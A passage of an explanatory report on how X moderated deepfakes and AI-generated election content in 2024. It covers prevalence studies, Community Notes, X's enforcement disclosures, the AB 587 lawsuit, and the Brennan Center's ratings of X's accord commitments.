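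Chen and colleagues' 12 percent figure covers all AI images, including obvious jokes and illustrations, not just deceptive ones. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a detector and tested it on a set in which half the images were AI-generated. Genuine images make up a much larger share of posts on X, so even a small rate of false alarms could noticeably inflate the estimate. On the other hand, the researchers did not cover video or cloned audio, and their data end five weeks before election day.

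That study has no comparable count of views, but *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026) provides one for Canada's federal election in April 2025. It classified 7.9 percent of election-related images on X as AI-generated, and it calls all of these deepfakes, whether or not they show a real person. These images drew only 0.5 percent of views, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1 percent. Realistic fabricated images were rarer but drew more views than most other kinds. Within six months, 13.8 percent of posts with AI images had disappeared from X, compared with 13.0 percent of the others, so there was little sign that X was singling them out for removal.

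AI fakes are also a minority of the misleading posts that contributors correct. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) studied 82,076 posts from around the world that had received displayed notes between January 2023 and January 2025. About 7.3 percent, or 6,024 posts, involved AI-generated content. A language model classified 39 percent of those, or roughly 2,300, as political. Community Notes therefore corrected some political AI content, but the paper does not report how much of it concerned the US election.

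Those posts received about 12 percent more views than other misleading posts after the researchers adjusted for differences in content and accounts. In the Canadian data, however, AI images got fewer views than other images. The results probably differ because Drolsbach and colleagues looked only at posts with displayed notes, which leaves out the many AI images that hardly anyone sees or corrects.

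Contributors seem to find it somewhat easier to agree about AI fakes than about other misleading media. Whether a clip is synthetic is a factual question, and contributors can often point to visible flaws or a detection tool. In the data of Chrysidis and colleagues, which run to January 2026, 36 percent of AI-generated videos had at least one note with a verdict, compared with about 30 percent of genuine videos with false captions. But contributors took longer to propose a first note on the AI videos, with a median of 11.3 hours compared with 9.1 hours for the miscaptioned ones.

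When a clip's defenders call it satire, contributors who agree that it is fake may still disagree about whether viewers need to be told. This may be why the note on Kohls's video, which contained words Harris never spoke, stayed hidden. Confirming that would require the individual ratings.

Political deepfakes by people other than Musk were circulating on X well before the campaign. Corsi and colleagues found that 58 percent of the AI-generated videos contributors identified in posts from December 2022 to September 2023 were political. The most viewed included a fake Biden announcing a draft to send troops to Ukraine and Taiwan, and a fake conversation between Biden and the Democratic representatives Nancy Pelosi and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. None of these research teams measured how many deepfakes about the 2024 US election received a displayed note, so the program's success rate on them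 is unknown.

The evidence suggests that AI fakes were a small part of election misinformation on X, and that ordinary false claims about voting were a larger problem. But even one fake could reach a large audience. The Center for Countering Digital Hate recorded 135 million views for a post of the Harris deepfake on which an accurate note remained hidden. That post accounted for about 6 percent of all views of the 209 posts in its study.

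## What did X report about enforcement, and how was it rated against the accord?

The only enforcement figures X is known to have published for the manipulated-media rule cover the last three months of 2023, before the primaries and the Munich accord. X gave them to California in April 2024, under protest, because a state law required it. X later won a court case that let it omit such figures. The two main outside assessments of its work on the accord, by Senator Mark Warner and the Brennan Center, therefore relied on a letter X wrote in June 2024, seven weeks before Musk posted the Harris video.

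### The last quarter of 2023

X told California that in three months it had labeled 2,659 posts under the rule and removed 4. That is about 29 labels a day, so X was still using the rule. X did not say which countries the figures covered, but they are probably worldwide, because it also counted 25 million user reports of abuse and harassment in those three months, far too many for California alone.

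These figures don't show how many of the labels were on deepfakes, because X gave no breakdown by type of media and the rule also covers genuine footage with a false caption. Many of the labels may have been on miscaptioned footage of the Israel-Hamas war, which began in the first week of the period. X also gave no figures for how many people saw the posts or how many users appealed.

X also wrote that it enforced the rule "proactively" and that users could not report violations of it. X therefore had to find deepfakes of candidates itself or hear about them from a partner. This also makes the figures harder to judge, because there are no user reports to compare with the number of removals, as there are for abuse and harassment.

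X did not include the manipulated-media rule in its list of policies under which it restricted the reach of posts, although reduced visibility was one of the rule's penalties.

X took even less action under its civic integrity policy, which covers false information about how to vote. It removed 8 posts and restricted the reach of 18, which together had 462 views. (X's tables are not fully consistent, and one gives the number of restricted posts as zero.) X also told California that on 5 February 2024, eleven days before it signed the accord, it had dropped its policy on misinformation during crises.

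### No known figures for the campaign

In September 2024, X published its first transparency report since Musk's takeover (ABC News, *X releases its first transparency report since Elon Musk's takeover*). According to X's *Global Transparency Report H1 2024*, the company removed or labeled nearly 10.7 million posts between January and June. Its *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* gives a figure of 10.1 million for the rest of the year.

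Neither report has a row for manipulated media or civic integrity. Both divide their totals among ten other policies, and the ten numbers always add up exactly to the total, so X apparently left manipulated-media labels out of the totals too. The closest category is "misleading and deceptive identities", with 62 posts in the first half of the year and 76 in the second, but that policy covers impersonation and fake identities. The lack of user reporting could explain why the rule is missing from X's table of user reports, but not why it is missing from the table of enforcement actions.

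California's law should have filled this gap. The report due on 1 October 2024 had to cover January to June, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's guide for companies, *Large Social Media Companies Must Submit First Transparency Report*. X submitted a report that day, but it is unclear whether it included enforcement figures. A federal appeals court had ruled in X's favor four weeks earlier. The next report covered July to December, which included the Harris video and the election. X left the figures out of that report, citing a court injunction.

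### The suit over California's reporting law

The reporting law, AB 587, is separate from the deepfake laws California passed in 2024. It required social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether their terms defined categories of content such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, describe any policies on each, and count the posts they had flagged and acted on in each. A company that left out required information could face a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

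X sued in September 2023, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech. Its lawyer told the trial court that the law went beyond transparency and involved the government in X's editorial process, according to Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025). X also argued that the state could use the reports to pressure companies to change what they moderated. California replied that it was only asking companies to disclose their existing policies, and that they were free to have none. Judge William Shubb sided with the state in December 2023, finding that the reports would help people decide where to get their news.

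The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision on 4 September 2024. The case depended on how strictly the court should review the law. American courts are fairly lenient when a state requires businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell. But when a state compels other kinds of speech based on content, it must show that it has a compelling reason and that the law is written narrowly to serve it.

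Judge Smith (2024) applied the stricter test in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. He reasoned that the reports would make a company reveal its opinions on disputed political questions, such as whether posts about election fraud are misinformation. He added that California could have informed consumers less intrusively, perhaps by requiring companies to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. The state had not argued that the law passed the stricter test.

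In a February 2025 settlement, California conceded that the provisions on content categories were unconstitutional and agreed to pay X $345,576 in legal costs, as Goldman reported in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*. On 4 March, Shubb permanently blocked the state from enforcing those provisions against X. Companies must still publish their terms and describe in general how they enforce them. Goldman, a law professor who opposed AB 587 from the start, thinks some of the remaining law is also unconstitutional and expects companies to water down their answers.

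The Anti-Defamation League's *AB587 Revisited* reviewed the first two rounds of reports filed while the law was in force and found that they made key data much easier to locate. It considered X's report one of the easiest to read because X had answered the questions in order. However, X said it could not count how often users had shared posts before it acted on them.

The injunction stops California from demanding the figures, but X can still publish them. X was able to count its labels for late 2023, and it voluntarily published figures for ten other policies in 2024. A count of labels under its own rule would not have required X to adopt the state's categories or explain what it considers misinformation, which was the court's main concern. X had also promised in Munich to tell the public how it dealt with deceptive AI election content, though it had not specifically promised numbers. The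 court case therefore gives X a good reason to resist a legal duty to report, but it does little to justify withholding the label figures.

X also made it riskier for outsiders to collect the data themselves. Under terms of service that took effect on 15 November 2024, anyone who breaks X's rules to access more than a million posts in a day owes the company $15,000. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, objected to these terms. The change came too late to affect research during the campaign, but it could deter later research on the election.

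### X's letter to Senator Warner

Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the accord's signatories in May 2024 to ask what they were doing to carry it out. X's reply, dated 7 June, is the company's fullest known account of its work on the accord. In it, Fernández wrote that X "would put visible labels" on any manipulated media, including deepfakes, that a credible source had debunked. This promise was firmer than X's rule, under which it "may" label a post. He did not explain what counted as a credible source, how X would learn of a debunking, or whether satire was exempt.

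Musk's post of the Harris video seems to meet that standard. Experts quickly confirmed that the video was fake, yet the post still had no label after the weekend. X could reply that a parody does not need debunking when its maker admits it is fake. That argument is stronger for Kohls's post than for Musk's, which did not include the admission.

Fernández's other statements about AI were mostly plans. X was working on a feature that would let users label their own posts as AI-generated, and was "exploring" ways to detect such content. X had told California that it used image-processing models to find rule violations in general, but nearly four months after pledging to seek out AI fakes, it did not claim to have a tool designed to detect them. EU DisinfoLab (2024), a nonprofit that studies disinformation, observed on 1 July that X was the only platform in its comparison that had not announced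 any change to its AI content policy that year.

X reported more about its work with election officials. It had held webinars for secretaries of state and state election directors, was taking part in exercises with local officials, and promised state officials a direct channel for reporting posts. Officials could therefore alert X to a deepfake, even though ordinary users could not report one under the rule. Fernández gave no enforcement figures for manipulated media, although X had sent its figures to California only two months earlier.

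Warner published the replies on 7 August, twelve days after Musk's post. Twenty of the 24 companies had answered. In *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024), a statement from his office, he wrote that many companies had clear policies but that there was "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". He was also disappointed that few gave users clear ways to report impersonation, and deeply concerned that the industry had no robust system for sharing information about harmful AI content.

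Warner judged the signatories as a group and did not single out X or mention the Harris video. His complaint about enforcement fits X's letter well, since the letter contains no staffing or enforcement figures. His complaint about information sharing also fits well, since X promised only to keep exploring ways to work with other signatories. He also criticized how little companies did for local election officials, but X had more to report on this than his general criticism implies. X also let users report accounts that impersonated someone.

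### The Brennan Center's ratings

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (February 2025) rated each company on all eight commitments. The researchers used three rounds of company statements: the replies to Warner, progress updates for the accord's website in September 2024, and answers to questions the Brennan Center sent that December. They accepted these statements without checking them, and each company's final rating on a commitment was its best from any round.

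X did not take part in the second or third round. Its final ratings are therefore based entirely on the June letter.

| Commitment | X's rating | What X reported in June |
|---|---|---|
| Use technology to reduce the risk | Not met | An AI label for users, still in development |
| Assess AI models | Not met | Nothing |
| Seek to detect deceptive AI election content | Partly met | Safety teams, reporting channels for officials, and detection tools it was exploring |
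| Address that content | Met | Rules on manipulated media, elections and impersonation |
| Share good practice with other companies | Not met | An intention to explore collaboration |
| Tell the public about its response | Partly met | Public data and code for Community Notes |
| Talk to outside experts | Partly met | Contact with officials, regulators and nonprofits |
| Support public awareness | Partly met | Community Notes |

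X could earn its single "met", the top rating, by describing its rules, including a manipulated-media rule that was older than the accord. Publishing a policy was one of the accord's optional steps, and the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains in its appendix that the ratings were less demanding where the accord's wording was optional. X's rating came out after the election, but it is not evidence of how X treated the Harris video or any other deepfake during the campaign.

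The lowest rating also needs careful reading, because its full name is "Commitment not met or no information provided". Across all companies and rounds, about two-thirds of these ratings went to companies that had sent nothing in that round. The rest were for commitments a company skipped in its answer. X may have shared information with other companies without mentioning it in the letter. But it had two more chances to report such work and used neither, even though openness was one of the commitments.

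On detection, the Brennan Center criticized X for writing that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation without describing specific measures. The criticism could have been stronger, since that sentence in X's letter is about "bad actors and networks" trying to manipulate the platform, not deepfakes in particular. But the Brennan Center also did not mention X's statement that it was exploring ways to detect AI content.

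Other platforms reported more. TikTok responded in all three rounds and was finally rated as meeting six commitments and partly meeting two. This shows that a large platform could answer the questions, but it does not prove that TikTok handled deepfakes better, because its statements were also unverified and it had three chances to earn each rating.

X received low ratings on the first two commitments, which mainly concern companies that make AI tools. The researchers exempted companies from commitments that plainly did not apply to their products, but they did not exempt X, a social network, and X had not asked them to. The commitments became more relevant to X in August 2024, two months after the letter, when xAI added an image generator to Grok, its chatbot on X. Users soon made fake pictures of Trump and Harris with it. xAI had not signed the accord, but X had good reason to assess the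 risks itself because it was offering Grok to its own subscribers, who could post the results there.

### Changes since the election

By April 2025, X had merged the manipulated-media rule into a broader policy on authenticity. X told California that the merger had not removed or changed any policy language. That is hard to reconcile with the text of X's *Authenticity* (2025), which differs from the 2023 rule in several ways:

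| | April 2023 rule | April 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Likely harm | Unclear whether every altered clip had to meet this test | Required for both altered and out-of-context media |
| Altered media | Must be significantly and deceptively altered | Must also be "shared as authentic" |
| Satire | Allowed unless it caused significant confusion | No specific exception for media, but X allows "non-deceptive" sharing |
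| Labels | One of the listed penalties | Not one of the listed penalties |
| Reports from users | Not possible | Possible in the app |

The new wording would make it easier for X to allow a post like Musk's, because it puts more weight on how the user presented the clip, and Musk never claimed that the ad was real. X requires parody accounts to identify themselves in their names and profiles, but it has no similar rule for parody videos.

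In-app reporting is an improvement, and the accord had suggested something like it. The change to labels may matter less than it seems, because X still listed labels among its general enforcement options in April 2025. X introduced a "manipulated media" label that November and added measures for disclosing AI content in 2026, both too late to count toward the accord.
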